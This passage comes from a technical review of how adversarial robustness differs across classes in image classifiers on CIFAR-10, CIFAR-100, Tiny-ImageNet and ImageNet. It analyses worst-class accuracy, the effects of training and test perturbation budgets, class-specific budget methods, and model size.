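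*Human-in-the-loop* (2023) labelled each image with the most common human answer and counted the images in each class. The counts range from 981 to 1,015, compared with 1,000 per class in the original labels, so people as a group have no strong tendency to overuse or underuse any label. Cats could still be harder for people to classify, because labelling 50 cats as dogs and 50 dogs as cats would leave both totals unchanged. The individual labels are public, so anyone could compare human accuracy on cats with that on other classes.

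How hard an image is for people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for networks. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) found that some images are hard for people but easier for networks, and vice versa.

An attack can also change what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading model got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified them, and 727 were judged invalid because the correct class was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, about 280 images, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the model.

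For such an image, "dog" may be the reasonable answer even though the original showed a cat. About 280 images are less than 3% of the test set, but they would be a large share of any one class if concentrated there. Classifiers often label attacked cats as dogs, so cat is an obvious class to check. The judges were few and mostly belonged to the research team, so a count by class would need a larger, more independent group.

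## Gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The weakest class on CIFAR-10 usually has between 13% and 30% robust accuracy, but on datasets with 100 or more classes, the weakest class often has 0%. These datasets also have fewer test images per class, so each class's score is less certain.

### CIFAR-100 with a small network

In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, a 2025 student study at Brown University, Ahn trained a small residual network (ResNet-9) on CIFAR-100 and attacked it with PGD-20 at 8/255.

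| Training method | Test | Mean | Worst class | Best class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 69.4% | 39% | 91% | 12.7 |
| PGD adversarial training | Clean | 49.6% | 1% | 87% | 21.6 |
| TRADES | Clean | 47.7% | 11% | 87% | 17.3 |
| PGD adversarial training | PGD-20 | 22.3% | 0% | 65% | 17.5 |
| TRADES | PGD-20 | 19.6% | 0% | 67% | 16.4 |

The best CIFAR-100 class is almost as robust as the best CIFAR-10 classes, although mean robust accuracy is less than half as high. If all 100 classes were equally robust, chance would produce a gap of about 21 points, and the lowest class would score about 12%. The observed gaps of 65 and 67 points are about three times as large, so most of the difference between classes is not due to chance.

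Accuracy on clean images is nearly as uneven. Adversarial training with PGD widens the gap between the best and worst class from 52 to 86 points, and lower average accuracy does not explain this as well as it did for automobiles and cats on CIFAR-10. In log-odds, the gap grows from 2.8 with standard training to 6.5 with PGD and 4.0 with TRADES. The figure of 6.5 depends on a single correctly classified image in the worst class, but with three it would still be 5.4, almost twice the value for standard training. Ahn attributes the higher worst-class accuracy of TRADES to its use of clean images as well as attacked ones.

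### Would early stopping remove the zero?

Ahn trained every network for 200 epochs and reports no early stopping. Late in adversarial training, a network often keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, it lowered robust accuracy by 3.7 points overall and by 4.6 points in the worst class. Overfitting could therefore have reduced robust accuracy to zero in a weak CIFAR-100 class.

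Other groups' results suggest this is probably not the main cause. Pethick and colleagues also trained for up to 200 epochs but kept the checkpoint with the highest average robust accuracy on held-out images. In a second analysis, they chose the checkpoint based on its worst class instead. The table compares these networks with Ahn's and with two from Jin and colleagues.

| Source | Network and training | Clean: mean | Clean: worst class | Attack | Robust: mean | Robust: worst class |
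|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn | ResNet-9, PGD | 49.6% | 1% | PGD-20 | 22.3% | 0% |
| Ahn | ResNet-9, TRADES | 47.7% | 11% | PGD-20 | 19.6% | 0% |
| Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18, PGD, best average | 56.3% | 6% | PGD-20 | 28.2% | 0% |
| Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18, PGD, best worst class | 58.2% | 15% | PGD-20 | 26.2% | 2% |
| Jin and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, PGD | 54.6% | 19% | AutoAttack | 22.8% | 1% |
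| Jin and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, TRADES | 54.6% | 19% | AutoAttack | 23.6% | 1% |

The worst class has 0 to 2% robust accuracy in all six rows, with and without early stopping. The worst-class clean accuracy of 1% is more unusual. Overfitting may have contributed to it, but TRADES reached 11% after the same 200 epochs. Adding IDBH, a strong data augmentation method, to Ahn's PGD training raised average robust accuracy to 24.3%, but worst-class clean accuracy stayed at 1%. The small network or an unlucky run could also be responsible. Only an early-stopped run of the same ResNet-9 would separate these causes.

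Ahn nevertheless calls robust overfitting the main obstacle to equal robustness, and gives the class "fox" as an example. A network trained with an attack budget of 1/255 had over 80% robust accuracy on the training images of foxes and 0% on the test images. This gap probably overstates the overfitting, because the test attack used a budget of 8/255, while the training figure appears to come from much weaker attacks at 1/255.

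### Zero correct out of 100 images

The lowest score is partly due to chance, so a class that scores zero on CIFAR-100 could easily have a true accuracy of 2 or 3%. Its true accuracy could not plausibly be near the average, because a class with 22% accuracy would almost never score zero.

Training methods that favour weak classes have barely raised the robust accuracy of the worst class. Ahn tested eight adversarially trained networks, including versions with CFA and FRL, and seven had a class with 0% robust accuracy. The eighth, TRADES with FRL, reached 1% on its worst class, with a mean of only 15.9%. Pethick and colleagues' method, which draws training images more often from classes that the network gets wrong, raised the worst class from 0% to 4% but lowered the mean from 28.2% to 25.2%. The best method in Jin and colleagues' comparison also reached 4% on the worst class. A rise from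 0 to 4 correct images is too small to distinguish from chance in a single run.

### The ten weakest classes

The average of the weakest tenth of the classes is a steadier guide. Zhao and colleagues report it for two networks.

| Network | Training method | PGD: mean | PGD: weakest 10% | AutoAttack: mean | AutoAttack: weakest 10% | AutoAttack: relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
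| ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 24.6% | 3.2% | 21.8% | 2.3% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 27.7% | 5.6% | 23.6% | 3.2% | 0.76 |
| MobileNet-v2 | PGD adversarial training | 28.6% | 5.3% | 24.4% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| MobileNet-v2 | TRADES | 29.4% | 6.2% | 24.4% | 3.2% | 0.74 |

The class with zero robust accuracy is not an isolated outlier. Under AutoAttack, only about 23 to 32 of the 1,000 images in the ten worst classes are classified correctly. If all 100 classes were equally robust, the ten lowest would still total about 150 by chance. Zhao and colleagues' method raises the ResNet-18 figure for the ten worst classes to 5.6%, which is better evidence of an improvement than one or two extra correct images in a single class.

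Robust accuracy varies more between classes on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in relative terms, but not in absolute terms. Under AutoAttack, the same combinations of network and training method have relative standard deviations of 0.35 to 0.41 on CIFAR-10, about half the CIFAR-100 values. The standard deviation in percentage points is almost the same on both datasets, between 16 and 19. Because the mean is roughly half as high on CIFAR-100, this spread puts many more classes close to zero. The relative measure therefore better reflects how the weak classes perform in this case.

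### Weak and strong superclasses

Ahn averaged robust accuracy over all eight adversarially trained networks and ranked the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. They fall into two groups, each listed here from strongest to weakest:

- **Above 19%:** large natural outdoor scenes, fruit and vegetables, flowers, large man-made outdoor things, household furniture, vehicles 2, household electrical devices, food containers, fish, trees, vehicles 1, insects, medium-sized mammals.
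- **Below 13%:** non-insect invertebrates, large omnivores and herbivores, aquatic mammals, reptiles, large carnivores, people, small mammals.

No superclass falls between 13% and 19%. Each superclass has 500 test images, so the standard error of its accuracy is below 2 points. If all 20 superclasses were equally robust, chance would spread their accuracies over about 7 points, and a 6-point gap between neighbours in the ranking would be very unlikely. Ahn also found a similar group of superclasses at the bottom for each training method separately.

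The ranking resembles that of CIFAR-10, where animals are less robust than vehicles, but the division is less clean because insects, fish and medium-sized mammals are all in the upper group. A fairly robust superclass can also contain a very weak class. Fox, a medium-sized mammal, has robust accuracy below 5% in Ahn's PGD and TRADES networks.

Similarity within a superclass probably explains part of the pattern, but it cannot explain the whole ranking. The "people" superclass consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman, which are hard to tell apart at 32 × 32 pixels. Benz and colleagues found that a network often confused these five classes with one another and almost never with reptiles. But the five classes of trees (maple, oak, palm, pine and willow) also look alike, and trees are in the upper group.

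### Did Tian and colleagues count all 100 classes?

Tian and colleagues report a gap of 44 points on CIFAR-100, compared with Ahn's 65. They used a larger network, ResNet-18, and the same PGD-20 attack at nearly the same budget. For both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes, and they do not say how many classes their table of gaps and variances covers.

The tabulated gaps appear to cover 12 classes. If class accuracies follow a normal curve, the gap between the best and worst classes should be about 3.3 standard deviations for 12 classes, 5.0 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. Based on the variances in Tian and colleagues' table, the gap is 3.0 standard deviations for the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network and 3.1 for the ImageNet one. In Ahn's results, which cover all 100 classes, it ranges from 3.7 to 4.4. The tabulated gap of 44 points also falls within the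 range of 40 to 50 points that Tian and colleagues describe for their plots.

The two studies then agree fairly well. Twelve random classes from Ahn's PGD-trained network would have an expected gap of about 57 points, and the gap could easily differ by 13 points or more from one random dozen to another. Chance would produce a gap of at most 16 points among 12 equally robust classes, so the 44-point gap mostly reflects real differences between the classes, though it isn't the gap for all of CIFAR-100.

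### Tiny-ImageNet

Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 50 test images each. Recent papers on adversarial training often include it, but usually report only averages. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) give the most recent baselines in the table. The network from Jin and colleagues was trained with 50 million generated images.

| Source | Network and training | Clean mean | Attack | Robust mean | Robust worst class |
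|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18, PGD | 47.8% | PGD-20 | 23.5% | 0% |
| Jin and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 65.2% | AutoAttack | 31.3% | 0% |
| *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* | PreActResNet-18, PGD | 43.2% | AutoAttack | 17.4% | – |
| *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* | PreActResNet-18, TRADES | 46.7% | AutoAttack | 16.3% | – |
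| *Robust Alignment* | ResNet-18, TRADES | 46.8% | AutoAttack | 16.6% | – |
| *Robust Alignment* | WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 51.1% | AutoAttack | 20.0% | – |

Jin and colleagues' network has by far the highest average in the table but still has a class at zero, even though its clean accuracy is at least 26% in every class. A zero on 50 images is weaker evidence than a zero on 100, because a class with 6% true accuracy would score zero on 50 images about once in 22 tests. But if all 200 classes were as robust as the average in either of the first two rows, a zero in any of them would be extremely unlikely.

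Zhao and colleagues again provide a steadier measure, though not for PGD training or TRADES. They used distillation instead, training a PreActResNet-18 to imitate a larger robust network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy averaged 18.8% over all classes, but the 20 weakest averaged only 0.9%, or nine correct images out of 1,000. If all 200 classes were equally robust, chance alone would put the average of the weakest 20 at about 9%. Their fairness method raised the accuracy of the weakest 20 to 2.3% and lowered the overall average to 17.7%.

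### ImageNet

The evidence for ImageNet is very limited. The most striking figure, a gap of up to 80 points, comes from a dozen classes and a single ResNet-50 in a study by Tian and colleagues. They trained the model with a fast method that uses single-step FGSM instead of PGD, and tested it with 50-step PGD. The perturbation budget in both training and testing was 0.007, or about 1.8 levels per colour value, which is less than half the usual 4/255.

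Sampling error explains little of this gap, accounting for at most 37 of the 637 squared points of variance between the classes. The gap does depend on which 12 classes happened to be included, but adding the other 988 could not narrow it. This network's gap across all 1,000 classes must therefore be between the 78 points in their table and 100 points.

The gap grew during training. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the recipe's three-stage schedule, but did not check by training the same network with another schedule. A simpler explanation is that every class starts with robust accuracy near zero, so large differences can appear only once some classes have become robust.

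This network is weak evidence about current models. *GF-Score* lists 26.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a published ImageNet model trained with the same fast recipe. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 62.3% under AutoAttack for Swin-L, a large vision transformer with 300 epochs of adversarial training, and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. Those two figures come from 1,000 random images, about one per class, which is too few to estimate accuracy for each class.

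Three other sources cover more classes or models, but each has a serious limitation. Amerehi and Healy report that accuracy under PGD has a standard deviation of 15.8 points across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Removing sampling error lowers this only to 14.6 points, but they did not list individual classes. Benz and colleagues show accuracy for all 1,000 classes for five adversarially trained models, but only on clean images. *GF-Score* scores five models by class but does not attack them.

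The best class-wise AutoAttack results on ImageNet photographs come from Imagenette, a subset of only ten easily distinguished classes, such as church, parachute and garbage truck, with roughly 390 test images each. Pethick and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it with PGD at 8/255.

| Test | Mean | Worst class | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.4% | 71.5% | 14.9 |
| PGD-20 | 62.9% | 28.5% | 34.4 |
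| AutoAttack | 59.1% | 22.5% | 36.6 |

If all ten classes were equally robust, sampling error would put the lowest only about 4 points below the mean, so sampling error alone can't explain this difference. As on CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowers accuracy more in the worst class (6.0 points) than on average (3.7 points). Large gaps can therefore occur without small, blurry images or a thousand competing classes.

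The gap in robust accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes is unknown for current models. Running AutoAttack on all 50,000 validation images would give 50 results per class, enough to estimate the overall spread and the average of the weakest 100 classes, but not to identify the weakest class.

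## How the gap changes with the perturbation budget

Every result on class differences depends on two budgets. The training budget limits the changes made to training images, and the test budget limits the changes an attacker can make to test images. Raising the training budget produces a different network, while raising the test budget strengthens the attack on the same network. Most published figures for CIFAR-10 use 8/255 for both, so they cannot show how the gap changes with either budget.

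### A larger training budget

In the main experiment on the training budget, Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training at 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, for 120 epochs each. They then attacked every network with FGSM, PGD-20 and CW at 16/255 and then at 20/255, both at least twice the usual test budget.

A larger training budget raised both the average robust accuracy and the variance between classes for every network, attack and test budget. Ma and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between robustness and equality, and they prove a matching result for a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes. They also report the ResNet-50's accuracy on four classes under FGSM at 16/255.

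| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Mean of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Ship gains 28.2 points and cat loses 4.2, so the gap between them grows from 22 to 55 points. To produce the rise in the mean, the six classes missing from the table must have gained about 15 points on average. Cat's loss is the clearest published sign that stronger training can reduce accuracy on weak classes, rather than just improve it less than on other classes. The gap between ship and cat also grows in log-odds, from 1.3 to 3.0, so the choice of scale does not explain it. By contrast, most of the widening between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 disappears in log-odds.

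The losses are small, though. If the test used all 1,000 cat images, the 4.2-point fall is about three times its sampling error, but Ma and colleagues report no error bars for repeated training. Across Wei and colleagues' five runs, worst-class accuracy at the last epoch had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The steady decline across four networks, and the similar decline for deer, make chance a less likely explanation.

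A bigger problem is that the attack is weak. FGSM takes one step and leaves the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 with an average accuracy of 28.9%, while PGD-20 leaves it with 3.3%. Cats are nearly always below average, so their accuracy under PGD-20 was probably under 3.3% in that network, too low to fall by another 4 points. Cat accuracy under PGD-20 may even have risen with the training budget. The fall in cat accuracy is therefore evidence about single-step attacks and might not appear under a stronger attack.

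### Does robustness cost equality?

Ma and colleagues measure inequality only by the variance. The next table gives their variances at a test budget of 16/255 as standard deviations in percentage points, along with the relative standard deviations.

| Network and attack | Measure | Trained at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | Mean | 3.5% | 11.2% | 19.4% | 22.5% |
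| | Standard deviation | 3.2 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| | Relative standard deviation | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, PGD-20 | Mean | 3.3% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 23.9% |
| | Standard deviation | 2.6 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| | Relative standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18, FGSM | Mean | 29.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 42.9% |
| | Standard deviation | 13.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
| | Relative standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
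| ResNet-50, FGSM | Mean | 28.9% | 37.7% | 39.3% | 41.3% |
| | Standard deviation | 11.1 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 19.7 |
| | Relative standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Under PGD-20, the standard deviation of the ResNet-18's class accuracies more than triples as the training budget grows, but their relative standard deviation falls from 0.89 to 0.50. The CW results follow the same pattern. Under FGSM, the ResNet-50's class accuracies become less equal by both measures, while the ResNet-18's relative standard deviation first falls and then rises.

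Much of the rise in variance under PGD-20 is arithmetic. When the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 has an average accuracy of 3.54%, its ten class accuracies add up to 35.4 points. The variance would be largest if one class had all 35.4 and the other nine had none, which gives

$$V_{\max} = \frac{35.4^2}{10} - 3.54^2 \approx 113 \text{ squared points}.$$

The network trained at 16/255 has a variance of 128 squared points. The weaker network has too few correct answers to reach that variance, however they are distributed across classes, so its low variance is almost no evidence of fairness. The same holds for the ResNet-50, where the weaker network's variance cannot exceed 100 squared points and the network trained at 16/255 has a variance of 154.

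The relative standard deviation does not establish the opposite conclusion either. If it were calculated from error rates instead of accuracies, it would rise with the training budget in all four cases. A case against strong training requires evidence that the weak classes lose accuracy, and the averages and variances for PGD-20 cannot provide it.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, fairly adversarial training, also provides evidence against a strict trade-off between average robustness and equality across classes. It adds the variance of the class losses to the training objective as a penalty. On the ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 and attacked with PGD-20 at 16/255, it lowered the variance of robust accuracy across classes from 128 to 106 squared points, while average robust accuracy rose from 22.5% to 22.8%. The gain is modest and may come from a single run, but under a strict trade-off the average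 should have fallen.

Ma and colleagues found the same rise in variance with TRADES and on CIFAR-100. The relative standard deviation again falls instead. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, under PGD-20 at 16/255, it drops from 2.4 to 1.2 as the training budget increases from 4/255 to 16/255.

Some of the WideResNet results look like copying errors. In three of the four rows, the mean and variance for FGSM at 20/255 are identical to those for PGD-20 at 16/255. For the network trained at 4/255, this would mean that accuracy under FGSM falls from 39.2% to 5.2% when the test budget rises by 4/255, whereas the two smaller networks lose only 7 or 8 points. The WideResNet's TRADES results have a similar fault, since the average under PGD-20 is the same at both test budgets in all four rows. The table above therefore omits this network.

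### The same question at the usual test budget

A network trained at 4/255 has low robust accuracy against an attack at 16/255, so Ma and colleagues' experiment mostly compares such networks with more robust ones. Two other groups varied the training budget and kept the test budget at 8/255.

Wei and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked them with 10-step PGD. Because worst-class accuracy varies a lot between epochs, they averaged each class's accuracy over two 20-epoch windows, one around the peak of overall robustness (epochs 101 to 120) and one at the end of training (epochs 181 to 200).

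The strong classes kept improving up to 16/255, while the weak classes, above all bird, cat and deer, improved only up to 8/255 and then declined. Overall robustness barely changed beyond 8/255, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Robustness therefore shifted from the weak classes to the strong ones. This is better evidence of such a shift than the fall in cat accuracy under FGSM, because it appears under a multi-step attack at the usual budget.

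At the end of training, however, a larger training budget helped every class. Wei and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which larger budgets reduce. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) offers a plausible reason. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test set began to fall rapidly just as the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Training accuracy on the easiest images stayed the same. The paper studies individual images, not classes, but weak classes presumably contain more than their share of hard images, and a larger budget makes those images harder to memorise. Whether a larger budget lowers robust accuracy on cats can therefore depend on which checkpoint a researcher saves.

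Ahn ran a similar sweep on CIFAR-100, training a ResNet-9 at seven budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 with both PGD adversarial training and TRADES. Average robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose up to a training budget of 8/255, then hardly improved for PGD training and declined for TRADES. The standard deviation between classes tended to grow with the budget, so past 8/255 the relative standard deviation grew too. Robust accuracy therefore became less equal across classes in both absolute and relative terms, unlike in Ma and colleagues' PGD results.

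Two classes mark the extremes:

- **Chair:** robust accuracy rose with the training budget up to 6/255. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a network with standard training, even at 16/255, and the attack at 8/255 cost the class less than 15 points.
- **Fox:** robust accuracy stayed below 5% at every budget with both training methods. Clean accuracy fell sharply, to under 20% for the PGD-trained networks at the larger budgets.

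Robust accuracy on foxes was already close to zero, so stronger training lowered clean accuracy on foxes instead. Ahn also tracked accuracy on the training images. It rose smoothly to a high level for chairs at every budget, but fluctuated throughout training for foxes. With 100 test images per class, a robust accuracy below 5% is too imprecise to show whether the budget had a small effect on foxes.

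### Why stronger training might help weak classes less

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with a small model. Each input has one reliable feature, $x_1$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and $d$ faint features, $x_2, \dots, x_{d+1}$. The label $y$ is also $+1$ or $-1$. The reliable feature equals the label with probability $p_y$, and an attack cannot flip it. Each faint feature follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is less than ½. The faint features lean only slightly towards the label, so an attack can cancel them. The classifier combines the two kinds as

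$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\!\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\right),$$

where a larger $w$ means more reliance on $x_1$. The only difference between the classes is that $x_1$ is right less often for the hard class.

Wei and colleagues prove that the best value of $w$ increases with the training budget, for budgets up to $\eta$. Training with a larger budget therefore shifts the classifier from the faint features to the reliable one, which works poorly for the hard class. As $w$ grows, both classes gain robust accuracy, but the hard class gains less. Past a certain point, increasing $w$ also reduces clean accuracy in both classes, especially the hard one.

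The model fits the clean accuracy of foxes and chairs well. It does not predict the decline in robust accuracy for birds, cats and deer beyond 8/255, because its hard class never loses robust accuracy. Real networks must involve some further mechanism, perhaps competition between similar classes, which the model represents only crudely because it has a single boundary and one reliable feature.

Raising the TRADES weight $\beta$ also makes training stricter, and it had a similar effect when Wei and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 1 to 8. The strong classes became more robust and lost little clean accuracy, while the weak classes gained little robustness and lost a lot of clean accuracy.

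### A separate training budget for each class

If weak classes do best at a lower training budget, giving them one should help. Wei and colleagues test this in CFA, which updates the budget of class $k$ after every epoch:

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\epsilon .$$

Here $t_k$ is the robust accuracy on the training images of class $k$, $\epsilon$ is 8/255, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for PGD adversarial training. A class with 30% robust training accuracy gets a budget of 6.4/255, and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255. Bird, cat, deer and dog all ended up with budgets below 8/255. Changing only the budgets raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.1% to 22.8% and overall accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6%. With TRADES, worst-class accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

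Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) used the same rule in FAIR-TAT, a method whose training attacks push each image towards a chosen wrong label. They compared the rule with a constant budget for two ways of choosing that label.

| Choice of wrong label | Training budget | Overall accuracy, PGD | Worst-class accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Constant | 43.6 ± 0.7% | 19.0 ± 1.9% |
| At random | Set for each class | 46.2 ± 0.5% | 18.4 ± 0.9% |
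| By how often the network wrongly assigns it | Constant | 43.5 ± 0.6% | 17.7 ± 2.7% |
| By how often the network wrongly assigns it | Set for each class | 46.6 ± 0.6% | 19.7 ± 1.1% |

The average clearly improves, but the worst class does not clearly change in either case, given how much the runs vary. Part of the improvement in the average may also come from larger budgets overall. Attacks aimed at a fixed label are weaker, so the network has higher training accuracy and the rule sets larger budgets.

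Lee and colleagues recommend the opposite, and their method, DAFA, gives a weak class a larger training budget than similar classes. They tested the idea on networks trained only to distinguish birds from cats, varying each class's training budget and evaluating every network at the same budget.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. CFA lowers the budget for both cats and dogs, so it mainly changes the budgets of animals relative to vehicles, with little change between cats and the classes most similar to them. DAFA changes the budget of cats relative to dogs. In the sweeps of Ma and colleagues, Ahn, and Wei and colleagues, every class gets the same increase, so the weak class gains no advantage over similar classes. The difference in budget between similar classes may matter more than the level, but showing this would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

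### A larger test budget

For a fixed network, a class's robust accuracy against a perfect attack can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one permits. Once robust accuracy reaches zero in every class, the gap is also zero, as it is for a network with standard training at 8/255. Real networks fail at budgets much smaller than 128/255, but that budget guarantees zero robust accuracy in at least nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for any network. This is because an attacker can then turn every picture into the same grey square, and the network can give that square only one label.

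Ma and colleagues' results at 16/255 and 20/255 show the decline. The table gives results for their ResNet-18 under PGD-20, with the value at 16/255 before each arrow and the value at 20/255 after it.

| Training budget | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 3.5 → 1.1% | 3.2 → 1.4 | 0.89 → 1.26 |
| 8/255 | 11.2 → 5.0% | 7.1 → 4.0 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| 12/255 | 19.4 → 10.0% | 9.9 → 5.9 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
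| 16/255 | 22.5 → 12.9% | 11.3 → 6.9 | 0.50 → 0.54 |

Raising the attacker's budget by four levels cut the standard deviation by 39 to 55%. By that measure, accuracy became much more equal across classes, but only because the networks failed more often. The relative standard deviation rises in every row because the mean falls proportionally faster than the standard deviation. The value of 1.26 is approximate because the published variance used to calculate it has only one significant digit.

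At small test budgets, the absolute spread grows with the budget. In Xu and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, trained at 8/255, the standard deviation between classes was 9.2 points on clean images and 15.6 under attack at 8/255. In Ma and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained at the same budget, it was 7.1 points at 16/255 and 4.0 at 20/255. These are different networks from different groups, but together the results suggest that the spread peaks somewhere below 16/255 and then shrinks. A study that tests only at 16/255 and above would therefore report a smaller gap than a study of the same network at 8/255, simply because of the budgets it tested.

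One way to avoid choosing a test budget is to use all of them. Nanda and colleagues do this with their curves, which show each class's robust accuracy as the budget grows. They summarise a class by the area under its curve, $A_c$, and compare it with the area $A_{\text{rest}}$ for all other images:

$$\sigma(c) = \frac{A_c - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{rest}}} .$$

The area under a class's robust accuracy curve equals the average distance from the class's images to the boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. A value of −0.3 therefore means the class's images are on average 30% closer to a boundary than the rest. Choosing a huge budget can't drive the measure to zero. However, the measure gives the same weight to budgets of no practical interest, and a few images very far from any boundary can raise the score of a class whose other images are easy to attack. It also requires the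 distance for every image, and attacks can only give an upper bound on that distance.

### Raising both budgets together

Someone who expects a stronger attacker would also train for one. Pethick and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the same budget for both, first 8/255 and then 12/255.

| Both budgets | Clean: mean | Clean: worst class | PGD-20: mean | PGD-20: weakest two classes | PGD-20: worst class |
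|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.4% | 63.3% | 51.4% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| 12/255 | 75.1% | 38.5% | 40.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% |

The worst class's robust accuracy falls from just under half of the mean to less than a quarter of it, although the gap in percentage points grows only from 28 to 31. These robust figures depend on both the training budget and the test budget. Clean accuracy is measured without an attack, so it shows the effect of the training budget alone. Stronger training lowers clean accuracy by 25 points for the worst class and by 7 points for the mean.

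Part of that difference may be due to chance. Clean accuracy in the worst class averaged 57.5% across three runs at 8/255, rather than 63.3%, and using that average reduces the loss to 19 points. This is still about three times the standard error of the loss if runs at 12/255 vary as much as those at 8/255.

Some of the damage at 12/255 is avoidable. Pethick and colleagues' method, which samples weak classes more often, gave the worst class 57.3% clean accuracy and 17.0% robust accuracy. Mean robust accuracy fell by less than 2 points, to 38.7%.

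## Model size, extra data and overall robustness

The most robust published classifiers are much larger than the networks in most class-wise studies, and most were trained on extra images. If more robust networks also had more even accuracy across classes, progress on average robustness would gradually narrow the gap between classes. Two surveys of published models reach opposite conclusions about whether they do, and experiments that change only the size of the network are also inconclusive.

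### Three network sizes with the same training

Ma and colleagues trained networks of three sizes at each training budget, so their results also allow a comparison by size. The table shows the variance between CIFAR-10 classes, in squared percentage points, at a test budget of 16/255. It leaves out PGD-20 because of the suspected copying errors in the WideResNet figures.

| Attack | Training budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-32-10 |
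|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4/255 | 190 | 124 | 230 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 234 | 236 | 246 |
| FGSM | 12/255 | 312 | 315 | 258 |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 352 | 389 | 273 |
| CW | 4/255 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| CW | 8/255 | 61 | 68 | 74 |
| CW | 12/255 | 109 | 116 | 96 |
| CW | 16/255 | 138 | 161 | 100 |

The variance rises from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 in six of the eight rows. From ResNet-50 to the WideResNet, it rises at the two smaller training budgets and falls at the two larger ones. The relative standard deviation doesn't change consistently with model size either. For networks trained at 8/255 and attacked with CW, it is 0.64 for ResNet-18, 0.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.67 for the WideResNet.

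The largest network, the WideResNet, was not always the most robust. When trained at 16/255, it had 17.1% accuracy under CW, while the two smaller networks had 22.0% and 22.6%. Robust overfitting may explain this, since a wide network can memorise attacked training images more easily.

Other groups' comparisons of smaller and larger networks also give conflicting results. With PGD adversarial training, Tian and colleagues found a smaller gap between classes in the larger network. With TRADES, Li and Liu found slightly lower worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack in the larger network, but Jin and colleagues found it was higher. Most of these differences are small enough to come from variation between training runs.

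### Relative differences shrink in RobustBench

Croce and colleagues compared the class accuracies of the CIFAR-10 models available from RobustBench. To cover the whole test set, they used a shortened version of AutoAttack's APGD-DLR that targets three wrong classes for 20 steps each. Its results differed from the full AutoAttack's by less than half a percentage point on average.

The relative standard deviation fell as average robust accuracy rose, following a strong linear trend. Croce and colleagues conclude that improving robustness reduces the disparity between classes. MART was an exception, with a noticeably higher relative standard deviation than other methods with similar robust accuracy (around 57%). In Tian and colleagues' results, MART's accuracy also varied more between classes than that of TRADES under their stronger attack.

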